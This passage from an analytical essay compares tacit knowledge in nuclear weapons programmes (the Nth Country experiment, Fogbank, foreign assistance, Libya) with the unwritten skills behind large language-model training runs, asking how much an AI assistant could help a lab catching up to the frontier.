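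The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and get technical support, but they had to avoid classified information. They also had to communicate with their supervising committee in writing, because the managers worried that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would give something away. This precaution was sensible, but it also removed the kind of contact that had taught people to build lasers.

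Livermore expected the experiment to last a year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of work. The physicists chose the harder of the two approaches the Americans used in 1945, partly because they found it more interesting. They acknowledged that they could have finished the other one much sooner. Two reviewers called this a logical choice for a scientist, but said that the government of an Nth country might prefer quick results.

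People disagree about whether the design would have worked. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argued that the heavily censored final report contained no evidence that anyone except the physicists thought it would. The reviewers had checked the design with codes that the physicists didn't have, disagreed with two of their figures, and wrote that confidence in the expected force of the explosion seemed "unwarranted". But Dobson remembered a senior Livermore designer, James Frank, telling the two of them that it would have made an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein thought this was too vague to mean much, and guessed that the explosion would have been a few kilotons at most, if anything.

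The records the archive has since published make his scepticism harder to maintain. Frank called the experiment a success in his introduction to the classified briefings on it, and a State Department notice described the result as a "workable" design. Outsiders can't check either claim from these documents. Still, it now looks more likely than not that a few clever people produced a reasonable bomb design from what they could find in a library.

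They did so only on paper, though. The experiment excluded the problems of engineering and fabrication. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops for making the parts, and a bunker for diagnostic tests, which were most of what had made Los Alamos so much bigger than its founders expected. A supporting estimate put the facilities for producing plutonium at $60 million, with several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year.

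Seen this way, the result fits the history quite well. Oppenheimer's guess in 1942 was about the theoretical problems, and a handful of physicists did eventually solve them, with better computers, two decades of extra literature, and the knowledge from the start that a bomb was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew that students and young scientists had drafted plausible designs from public sources, but didn't think this settled whether anyone could build one.

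When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the ones who had were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on understanding was much harder.

An AI model that had read everything published about training would give a follower lab something like the library these physicists used. The experiment suggests that this could help a lot when the team is deciding what to build, but it offers no evidence about the next stage, getting the design to work.

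### Could the skill disappear?

MacKenzie and Spinardi's most provocative claim is that the world could, in a limited sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons by losing the tacit knowledge needed to make them. Physics textbooks will survive almost anything short of social catastrophe, but people lose skills they don't practise, and a skill disappears when its last practitioners die without training anyone new. If everyone stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, say two generations, a government that later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it rather than copy it, even with the diagrams and perhaps some old weapons to look at.

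MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify this heavily. A future government would still know that a bomb was possible. It could recruit people with related skills from nuclear power stations and conventional arms factories. It might also settle for a crude bomb, which could take much less skill. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accept that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and say that South Africa did this to some extent. So they would keep strict controls on fissile material, and they don't think disarmament could last unless governments stopped wanting the weapons.

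The focus on designers is probably too narrow as well. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a whole weapons complex, which also includes materials, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons. This account fits the evidence from Los Alamos and Britain better than the idea that weapons depend on a few dozen irreplaceable experts. Veteran designers can't do much without a factory, and new factory staff may have trouble making what their predecessors made.

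In the 1980s the United States made Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. It then stopped production and dismantled the factory, except for a pilot plant that could make small test batches. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. By then, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left.

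NNSA knew this was a serious risk. It planned to open a new factory by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process, and to experiment in the pilot plant until then. But the factory opened about a year late, and for a time the agency moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

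GAO put the cost at $69 million, but only $22 million of that went to solving the production problems. Another $23 million went to developing a substitute material, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay.

NNSA said it "did not lose the recipe" for Fogbank, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), but admitted that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the restart. It also said the new material was at least as good as the old. The two accounts can both be true, because an agency can have a recipe and still lack the tacit knowledge to make the product.

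The delay had causes besides lost skill. The auditors noted that the factory's late opening, which they attributed to an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, corresponded almost exactly to the delay in the programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and managerial incompetence mattered at least as much as the lack of a trained workforce.

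The dates suggest a better estimate of how long relearning took. The factory opened in about March 2006, and NNSA says it was producing Fogbank successfully from the spring of 2008. That is roughly two years, about what the planners had originally allowed, and any new factory would have needed some of that time. This was for a single material, in a country that had made it before and still had a pilot plant. People did recover the knowledge, though with difficulty, and better record-keeping in the 1980s would probably have made that somewhat easier.

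### A "show slower"

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), Dennis concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". A weapons programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time for diplomacy and economic pressure. He therefore wanted American intelligence analysts to think about interrupting the acquisition of skill as well as blocking materials and equipment.

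Dennis's conclusion seems about right, but it relies heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi's work, so it isn't independent support for theirs. He also doesn't estimate how much the need for unwritten knowledge slows weapons development, which anyone deciding whether to withhold AI help would need to know.

Dennis also points out that the need for tacit knowledge changes over time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine and learn to use it. If manufacturers can build enough of a skill into equipment or software, newcomers don't need to learn it, and the delay shrinks.

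Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came close to testing whether published knowledge and purchased equipment are enough to build a bomb. From the mid-1970s, the programme was well funded and had plenty of computing power. Iraq searched the published literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs, and bought much specialised equipment from Western companies. It still had no bomb by 1991, partly because an Israeli air raid in 1981 disabled a reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium. But MacKenzie and Spinardi also cite a "lack of skilled personnel", which held back both the production of fissile material and the design of the weapon. Despite its purchases, Iraq had to develop much of the technology itself.

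## When outsiders help, does the skill transfer?

Some governments got much more from their foreign suppliers than the equipment Iraq bought. The help included technicians who stayed until a plant worked, training in the supplier's own laboratories and, in one case, invitations to watch the supplier's weapons tests. An AI assistant is also a form of outside help, and to replace missing skill it would have to do better than most foreign help with nuclear technology, which usually didn't lead to a working bomb.

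### Twelve countries that got help

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig looked for every case between 1945 and 2000 in which a capable supplier gave another state "sensitive nuclear assistance". He defines this as help designing or building a weapon, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help building a plant to make it. Research reactors, scientific exchanges and missiles don't count. He found twelve recipients. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000, as did six countries that had received no such help.

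That is a quarter of the recipients, compared with about 4% of the other countries in his data. Most of those other countries never tried to build a bomb, so Kroenig estimated how much help raised a country's chance of getting the bomb in any given year, after adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors. Help raised the chance by 711%, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, the increase was 338%.

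He also compared recipients with the most similar countries that got no help, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. Dropping China, Israel or Pakistan from the data, one at a time, did not change the findings. Still, the exact percentages are unreliable because only three recipients succeeded. Matching also can't adjust for unmeasured factors. If suppliers tended to pick competent, determined allies, the estimates would overstate the effect of help.

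His case histories also don't quite match his list. He presents Egypt as a country that failed to get the bomb after suppliers repeatedly turned it down, but his list includes French help with plutonium technology starting in 1980.

In Kroenig's analysis, outside help mattered, but domestic industry mattered much more. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity was about 31 times as likely to get the bomb in a given year as a similar country that fell short of this.

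The three recipients that succeeded also had unusually close contact with their suppliers. From the late 1950s, France built Israel a large reactor and a plutonium plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. The Soviet Union sent China parts and trained its technicians. When China later supplied enrichment technology to Pakistan, Chinese technicians stayed there until the plant was fully operational. Kroenig thinks such arrangements let recipients benefit from tacit knowledge the suppliers' scientists had acquired.

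Training abroad seems to have worked in a similar way. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, but nearly all sent their own scientists abroad early on and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Most of what the South Africans learned abroad concerned peaceful technology. This fits Matthew Fuhrmann's finding in *Spreading Temptation* that even innocuous-looking help, such as training nuclear scientists, makes the spread of weapons more likely.

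### Help that slowed a programme down

Alexander Montgomery argues almost the opposite in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. His main case is the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who stole plans for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate out the form of uranium needed for a bomb. Khan stole the plans from the European company Urenco and later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery reasons that if any outside help should have sped up weapons programmes, Khan's network should have.

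Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they left out the reasons for certain choices of materials and dimensions, so anyone who had to substitute something had to guess. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler machine to build Khan's, and then had to change all its other enrichment plans to fit. R. Scott Kemp of MIT, whose figures Montgomery cites, estimates that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, while simpler home-grown designs took two years on average.

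Khan's customers inherited these problems. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". His help also exposed them, because everyone in the network used the same parts and Western intelligence agencies could watch for those parts. By 2000 the agencies knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. Montgomery concluded in *Ringing In Proliferation* (2005) that none of Khan's three customers had significantly cut its development time.

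North Korea did the best of the three. It chose a better centrifuge design than the others and moved quickly to make the parts at home, probably by 2009. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges can't have made that test happen sooner.

Montgomery makes a good case that the help was much less useful than it looked. His claim that it slowed these countries down is less convincing. He compares six years with two, but the machines were different, and Pakistan might have been slow with a simple one too. He also observes that the states seeking help are often the least able to use it. If so, recipients would tend to have slow programmes even if the help did them some good.

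Kroenig counts Pakistan as a success for outside help and Montgomery treats it as a warning, but they are mostly describing different kinds of help. The stolen plans caused trouble, while the Chinese technicians who stayed on site seem to have been useful.

### Libya

Libya started pursuing nuclear weapons in 1970. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, describes the programme in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another, largely because the state was weak. Libyan scientists tried to produce centrifuges throughout the 1980s, "with zero results", as she puts it in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*.

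Libya then turned to foreign suppliers. Kroenig dates the first sensitive help from Pakistan to 1997, and lists plutonium technology, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Pakistan is the only other country on his list that received all three. According to Montgomery, buyers of centrifuge technology got incomplete plans and used or broken parts, with no quality control and no one's experience to draw on. Libya was also slow to start making its own parts.

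When Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in late 2003, Libya was far from having a nuclear bomb. Yet the head of the programme and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam both told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from the nuclear threshold. She calls this clearly unrealistic, but thinks senior officials may have believed it.

That mistake is a clue to what went wrong. Dictators like Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein weaken state institutions so that nobody can challenge them, but this leaves the state unable to plan, carry out and review a complicated project. The leader can then believe that everything is going well when nothing works. According to CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Saddam fragmented the Iraqi state, and Gaddafi went further by dismantling Libya's institutions in pursuit of a "stateless state".

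A lack of tacit knowledge explains only some of Libya's failure. A visiting expert could have told the Libyans which of their parts were no good, and perhaps how to make better ones, but couldn't have made a manager report the bad news or given the country an engineering industry. It is also uncertain how badly Libya wanted the bomb, since Montgomery notes that the programme may have been a bargaining chip. And Libya had made so little progress on its own before 1997 that Khan's help could hardly have set that progress back.

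### How much was management?

Jacques Hymans makes the broadest argument that management decides whether weapons programmes succeed in his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. He argues that scientists work well on such projects when their leaders give them ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. He finds that leaders with strong institutions around them tend to do this, while those who rule through personal loyalty tend to meddle.

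A roundtable on Hymans's book (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) describes the pattern he wants to explain. All seven states that began a serious weapons project between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in an average of seven years. Of the ten that have tried since 1970, only three succeeded, and the average time rose to 17 years. The scientific literature kept growing throughout, so a lack of published knowledge can't have slowed the later projects.

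However, the book's critics found plenty of exceptions. Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union ran the second most efficient nuclear programme in history under the sort of regime that should have made it fail. Gaurav Kampani noted that Saddam largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. Iraq also built missiles and chemical weapons under Saddam. Kampani thought Hymans had neglected Iraq's shortage of technical staff and its weak industry.

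Hymans replied that institutions don't determine the outcome, because a good manager can protect a project from a bad regime. He credits General Nie Rongzhen with doing this for China's bomb project under Mao. His reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any success in a badly run state can be credited to a good manager. Experts also disagree about how badly Iraq failed. Kampani concludes from Hymans's evidence that Saddam never came close to a bomb before 1991, whereas Braut-Hegghammer says the Gulf War interrupted the programme when it was on the verge of a breakthrough.

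Hymans makes the more modest claim, which is probably right, that well-run projects gain a lot from outside help, while badly run ones gain far less and may end up worse off. In Yugoslavia, he argues, international cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology gave talented scientists a way to leave, so when Tito ordered a bomb after India's 1974 nuclear test, the people who could have built it had gone. Fuhrmann struggled to think of another country where this happened, but the Yugoslav case does show why it mattered that South Africa's trainees came home.

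### The countries that did it alone

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) is the most serious challenge to the idea that denying know-how stops the spread of weapons. Since the 1950s, American policymakers had assumed that most countries couldn't produce bomb material without importing the technology. Kemp thinks that assumption was reasonable at first, because the work needed state-of-the-art engineering and manufacturing tools. But the basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and hasn't become harder to build, while ordinary industry has kept improving. He concludes that nearly all states could now make one without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

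Kemp's evidence is the history of centrifuge development around the world. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that he and his colleagues studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. They found that technology was a barrier at first, but that this barrier gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Fourteen countries got centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes him as saying that many or most developing countries could arguably reach that level today. Peter Jenkins, in a commentary on the article, reports that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Kemp also cites declassified American and British government studies that support his view.

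Many of the countries that developed centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp infers that their motives held them back, since their engineers could have handled the centrifuge work. He therefore thinks governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Relying on controls is even riskier because small centrifuge plants are very hard to detect.

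Kemp's evidence undermines the premise that newcomers need to get the skills for building a centrifuge from somebody who already has them. Competent engineers with a workshop and a couple of years could develop the skills by practising. They could also draw on skills that had become common in ordinary factories, which export controls on nuclear technology would not cover. The evidence is still consistent with the claim that building a centrifuge takes skills nobody has written down. Any new team presumably ran into problems like Iran's technicians assembling parts with bare hands.

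Collins's laser builders did need a teacher, which seems to conflict with this. But they worked in small laboratories and had other things to do, whereas a government that wants a centrifuge can keep paying people to find out what's wrong with it.

Kemp thinks controls still have some use. They force a country to develop the technology itself and spend time troubleshooting. They also help limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and they can add to the difficulties of a government that already struggles to run a research programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries that seem to have failed for this last reason. So he and Braut-Hegghammer agree that the hard part is building a capable organisation, and his evidence counts against the need for a teacher much more than against the need for such an organisation.

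His argument also depends on the goal staying fixed. A 1960s centrifuge can still make bomb material, however much better the newest ones are. The argument applies less to a technology in which last decade's version is of little use.

### A biological weapons programme and a stealth fighter

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the Soviet biological weapons programme got poor results for its enormous size, partly because of its own secrecy. Security rules divided the work among institutes and restricted what scientists could tell each other. When one site had to take over work from another, documents weren't enough and experienced staff had to move too.

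She finds some of the same problems on a much smaller scale in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had money and members with scientific training, yet its attempts at biological attacks caused no known casualties. Its leaders valued loyalty over relevant experience, and secrecy cut members off from people who could have corrected them. Both groups had educated people and written knowledge, but were organised in ways that stopped skill from spreading. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons in great secrecy.

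Industry is a harder test of Kemp's optimism about newcomers. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to match a rival's best weapon. Before the First World War, Germany caught up fairly quickly with Britain's *Dreadnought*, a new type of battleship, because German industry already had most of the skills it needed. A century later, China had much more trouble trying to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage.

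The Gillis explain this by the fact that weapons have become far more complex. A modern fighter has many parts that affect each other, so much of the important knowledge is about making them work together. That knowledge is specific to the product and spread across large teams, so a country can't get it from stolen files or from a good general engineering industry. China has since put large numbers of its own stealth fighters into service, which suggests that the barrier only delays countries, as it did with nuclear weapons. Still, the argument explains why a country might find it easy to build an old centrifuge and hard to build a new jet engine.

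A frontier model seems closer to the fighter in that it is complex and the standard keeps rising. It is closer to the centrifuge in that a company can test small versions cheaply and much of the necessary skill is now common in the software industry.

### What an always-available assistant would change

Outside help worked best when the recipient had an organisation that could use it, spent a long time in contact with people who had done the work, and had a chance to practise. Israel, China and Pakistan had all three to some degree, while Libya lacked most of them. There are too few cases to tell how much each condition mattered, especially since suppliers that sent people for years also tended to send better equipment and presumably cared more about the result.

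An assistant makes the most difference to a team's contact with outside expertise. Getting foreign experts to stay until a plant worked used to take an alliance, or at least a very willing seller. A team can use a model for as long as it pays for a subscription, and the model can answer every engineer at once. A model might also have helped with the gaps in Khan's plans by working out why a designer chose a certain dimension and what else would have to change if that dimension did. But the Chinese technicians in Pakistan brought experience as well as spare time, and a model may only have read about the work.

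An AI model could increase or reduce the hands-on practice a team gets. It can help the team plan a trial, notice a mistake and try again sooner, but it can't supply the chips for the trial, just as a centrifuge manual couldn't supply a workshop. If the model does most of the work itself, the team gets little practice and stays dependent on the seller. Montgomery lists dependence on foreign suppliers among the things that slow a nuclear programme down.

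The organisation is the hardest thing for an assistant to change. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect AI to have more power here. They answer Montgomery by pointing out that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so states are likely to have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. They may be right that a chatbot is easier to adopt than a centrifuge. They also expect AI to automate the transfer of tacit knowledge, but they offer no case in which this has happened. Knowing how to use AI also wouldn't have solved Libya's main problem, because an engineer who learned from a model that the programme was failing would still have had to tell Gaddafi.

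Few companies that could afford a frontier training run are as badly organised as Gaddafi's Libya was. Some are probably more like Sweden, with good engineers who could work out most of what they need if they had the equipment and a couple of years. An assistant would mainly save these companies time. It would help most at a company in between that can run a large project and has chips to practise on, but would otherwise keep getting stuck on problems that an experienced person could recognise.

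## What do people who run large training runs know that is not in the papers?

Most of the public evidence on how training runs go wrong comes from open projects and from Meta. Even open projects rarely release a complete logbook, as *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes when explaining its own hardware failures. Tunstall, who lectures on the subject, warns in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that research reports make every choice look obvious in hindsight, and that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". The few detailed records show some of those decisions.

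### From manual restarts to automatic recovery

In late 2021 Meta began training OPT-175B, an open model meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3, on 992 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. Each time, the team paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. In total, they took more than 100 machines out of service.

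The model itself also kept going wrong. Its error, called the loss, would climb and not come back down. The team could usually rescue the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and making the model learn in smaller steps, but they had to pick the right checkpoint. They noticed that two other measurements tended to become abnormal when the loss climbed, and learned to restart from one where both still looked normal. Some of their other ideas failed. When they switched to a simpler training algorithm, for instance, progress stalled and they switched back.

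Meta released the engineers' 114-page logbook from its OPT-175B training run. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says the logbook should help other researchers build on the work, and that the released notes also disclose the "human overhead" involved. A technical note on the run, *OPT-175B*, estimates that training was running only 52–59% of the time.

BLOOM, another open counterpart to GPT-3, was trained on a French public supercomputer from March to July 2022. Its developers had already spent several months on a smaller model, which Hugging Face, the company that led the engineering, calls a "complete failure" in *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. Hugging Face blames the number format the chips used for arithmetic, which couldn't hold large enough values. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*,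 emphasise a default setting for the model's starting parameters, which was much too large for a model of that size. Both problems may have contributed to the failure.

After training a larger model, teams at NVIDIA and Microsoft gave BLOOM's developers the same advice about the number format, which takes only a sentence to explain. It might have saved months if it had come early enough, much as a conversation could have helped the British laser builders with their electrodes. Hugging Face thanked both teams for their "experiential advice" and complained that the "hidden knowledge" of how to train such models rarely gets attention.

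Other faults appeared only at full scale. The software froze when the developers launched on all 48 of their machines, though it had worked on fewer. They found the two months before the launch much harder than the training. During the run, one or two chips failed each week, and each failure set training back by about an hour and a half on average. One person could monitor the run most of the time.

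By 2024, software was handling most of the recovery from interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model with 405 billion parameters, counts 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reached 97% useful training time over three months on 9,600 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

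Laboratory machines replaced skill in the polymerase chain reaction in much the same way. Newcomers can also now learn about recovery in a classroom. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, prepared for a course at Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) set aside half an hour for starting a run and an hour for keeping it running.

Faults that produce no error message are harder to automate away. ByteDance detected 5,948 of these, along with 38,236 that did produce one. It found the silent ones by watching for sudden jumps in the loss and a related measure, so they had already begun to damage the training. Adept, an AI company, illustrates the worry with three training curves. One slowly drifts off course, one hits an impossible number and stops, and one looks fine. Adept considers the last the most frightening, because engineers can tell that something is wrong with the other two.

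### Four faults in one run

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives the most useful account of how a team finds such a fault. The company trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 chips for about a month. The team had trained several models before and tested its changes carefully, but those tests missed four faults.

Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply. The team suspected the hardware and found that the slowdowns coincided with slow disk reads. A shared storage system was running out of room and evicting parts of the training data, which the run had to fetch again. The team copied the data onto every machine and kept a spare machine loaded in case one failed.

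That didn't stop the slowdowns. The team could reproduce them on any single machine, which ruled out a hardware fault, and the main remaining difference from their tests was the run's planned length. The program that fed data to the model was building an index that grew with the number of steps. Nobody on the team had used that program for a run this long, so they went back to the one from their previous model.

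The loss now looked noisier. This reminded the team of a bug from a few years earlier, when their code had shuffled documents but not the passages within each batch. The replacement program had a similar flaw. Their reserved time on the chips had already started, so they reshuffled the data in advance instead of rewriting the program.

The last fault was the most serious. For two days the logs looked normal, with training fast, the loss falling and test scores rising. But after a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), SmolLM3 was doing worse than the company's older, smaller model had at the same stage. The team listed what they hadn't tested and found a bug in how the software split the model between chips, which gave different parts the same random starting numbers. They fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap.

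They then restarted from the beginning. Continuing would probably have given them a model no better than the old one at almost twice the cost.

For three of these faults, a crucial clue came from the team's earlier work: a program that had worked before, an old bug that somebody remembered, and saved checkpoints from an earlier model. A newcomer using the same software would have hit the same bugs without those clues. It might still have found the bugs by elimination, but more slowly, and it might never have realised that the model was underperforming. Hugging Face suggests asking the developers of open models for their intermediate checkpoints, which would replace some of the missing history.

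### When experts disagree about a curve

While training a 32-billion-parameter model, Marin, an open lab, saw many more sudden spikes in the loss than it had seen in a smaller model or in trials of a larger one. The team posted the loss curve publicly and received contradictory advice. Some people said the run was doomed, others hedged, and some whom the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine.

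Marin kept training because the model recovered quickly after each spike and seemed to stay on course. But Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the spikes became persistent after about 70,000 steps. According to Marin, the rest of the run included a restart, a change of training algorithm, and finally a change to the model's architecture, which fixed the spikes.

The pessimists were right that something needed fixing, though the run could be saved, as the optimists had said. The experts who wrote to Marin didn't share a reliable rule for telling harmless spikes from dangerous ones, if one existed in 2025. Bekman and Foreman describe a similar case at Google, where the team training the PaLM model saw dozens of spikes at irregular intervals. The team never found the cause, but could get past a spike by going back to a checkpoint and skipping some of the data. The builders of the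 TEA laser also had something that worked before they could explain it.

### Sorting the skills

None of these teams uses Collins's categories, so the assignments below are a judgement. Most of the skills mix at least two kinds.

| Skill | Kind of tacit knowledge | What a lab may simply be keeping secret | Does learning it take many chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting faults early | Mostly relational, with some somatic recognition of curves | Monitoring tools and lists of known bugs | Partly, since some faults appear only at full size |
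| Choosing small experiments that predict large ones | Relational | Results of past experiments, especially failures | Yes |
| Judging data | Relational, and collective where it depends on what users want | The data and its proportions | Partly, since small runs can settle some questions |
| Deciding when to restart | Relational for the diagnosis, collective for what counts as good enough | Curves and checkpoints from earlier runs | Yes, unless another lab shares its records |
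| Coordinating many people | Collective | Little | No, but it takes a team with time to practise |

The need for chips isn't one of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge, because it concerns how people first acquire a skill, not whether they can write it down. Anyone can read about the fault that froze BLOOM's software on 48 machines, but somebody needed 48 machines to discover it. A lab that moves up to a scale nobody has written about will run into new faults.

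### Small experiments and data

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers made decisions by testing ideas on small models, but such tests sometimes mislead. When Meta's researchers added school mathematics problems to the final stage of training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved by 24% on a test of such problems, but the effect on the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible.

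Researchers have already made part of this skill explicit in formulas called scaling laws, which predict a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. The Marin team announced a predicted loss before launching a large run, and the run reached a lower loss than predicted (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

That lets others check the forecast, which few labs allow. But loss is only a rough guide to how useful a model will be, and SmolLM3's loss was falling while the model underperformed. The run was also small by frontier standards, since training Llama 3's largest model took nearly 400 times as much computation.

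To learn which small-scale results hold up at large scale, a lab has to run both the small test and the large one. Labs that have trained many models have a record of such pairs, and much of that record is probably secret rather than tacit, because it is stored in a database. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Epoch AI's JS Denain suggested that leading labs may track measures such as how much compute a new pretraining method saves. A leaked table of those results could greatly help a lab that is trying to catch up.

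Experts are often wrong about which data will make a model better. Hugging Face reports that training on scientific papers doesn't produce stronger models and can even make small ones worse, although the papers look like excellent training material. Earlier research recommended making code a quarter of the training data, but when the SmolLM3 team tried it, scores on English tests fell significantly, so they used 10%. Researchers at Meta found plenty of good text among the lines that one filter was deleting, but the filter still led to strong improvements.

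In all three cases an experiment settled the question, so a lab with spare chips can do without much of the taste. But experiments can't determine what a lab should aim for. People have to decide that, as Collins's baker does with a loaf. The SmolLM3 team, for example, chose 12% non-English web text partly because it expected most people to use the model in English.

The broader skill of deciding what is worth trying is often called research judgement. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers what technical problem would best explain why superintelligence didn't exist in 2036. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, answered that work gets held up wherever a model "has worse judgment" or can't check itself well enough. A model may write far more code than a person, but he said this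 doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a related possibility, in which models master everything people put into a test but still fall short in real work. Millidge thought this unlikely. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, focused more on how far today's training methods are from the best possible ones than on judgement. All three were explaining an outcome that Patel had asked them to imagine, so their answers aren't forecasts. But Schulman was also describing the present, which suggests that judgement was still scarce in September 2026.

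### Has open publication already made most of it explicit?

There is a good case that the practical knowledge needed for large training runs has now been published. Bekman and Foreman think the best way to learn is to read public training logbooks, because they show exactly what went wrong and how people fixed it. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* announcement offers "the complete recipe", including exact data mixtures. The Olmo team also released its data, and Marin documents its mistakes along with its successes. A newcomer can also copy a design that already works, as the Chinese developer of Kimi K2 did when it started from DeepSeek-V3's architecture. Hugging Face argues that this means inheriting years of other people's debugging, and estimates that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3.

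Two or three people is strikingly few next to the thousands who worked on the first atomic bombs, but the estimate has limits. It covers only pretraining for Llama 3, a 2024 model, and assumes enough compute. It also comes from people who have trained many models. The same playbook calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline", in which a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Its writers add that each new run still surprises them.

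The open record is also mostly about small runs. SmolLM3 and BLOOM each used 384 chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier run uses. Meta's Llama 3 report describes two problems that come with larger runs. When thousands of chips paused or resumed together, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts, and a single slow chip could hold up thousands of others without producing an error. A lab with 384 chips would have little chance to practise handling either problem.

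Published work therefore probably explains most of what a lab needs to know to train a model that would have been decent a few years ago. It also gives a lab trying to catch up with the frontier a much better starting point and a list of known mistakes, but that lab still has to find the faults that appear only at its own scale.

### Is organisation the scarcest skill?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, thinks the industry pays too much attention to star researchers and too little to how labs organise people. In *RSI's human factors*, Lambert (2026) argues that the organisation "can be more important than the best individuals". Lambert attributes Meta's recovery to its decision to break up the group behind Llama, which was known for political infighting, and uses xAI as an example of how repeated staff turnover can stifle a lab. Lambert also suggests that better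 organisation may be one reason the top Chinese labs keep up with far fewer resources.

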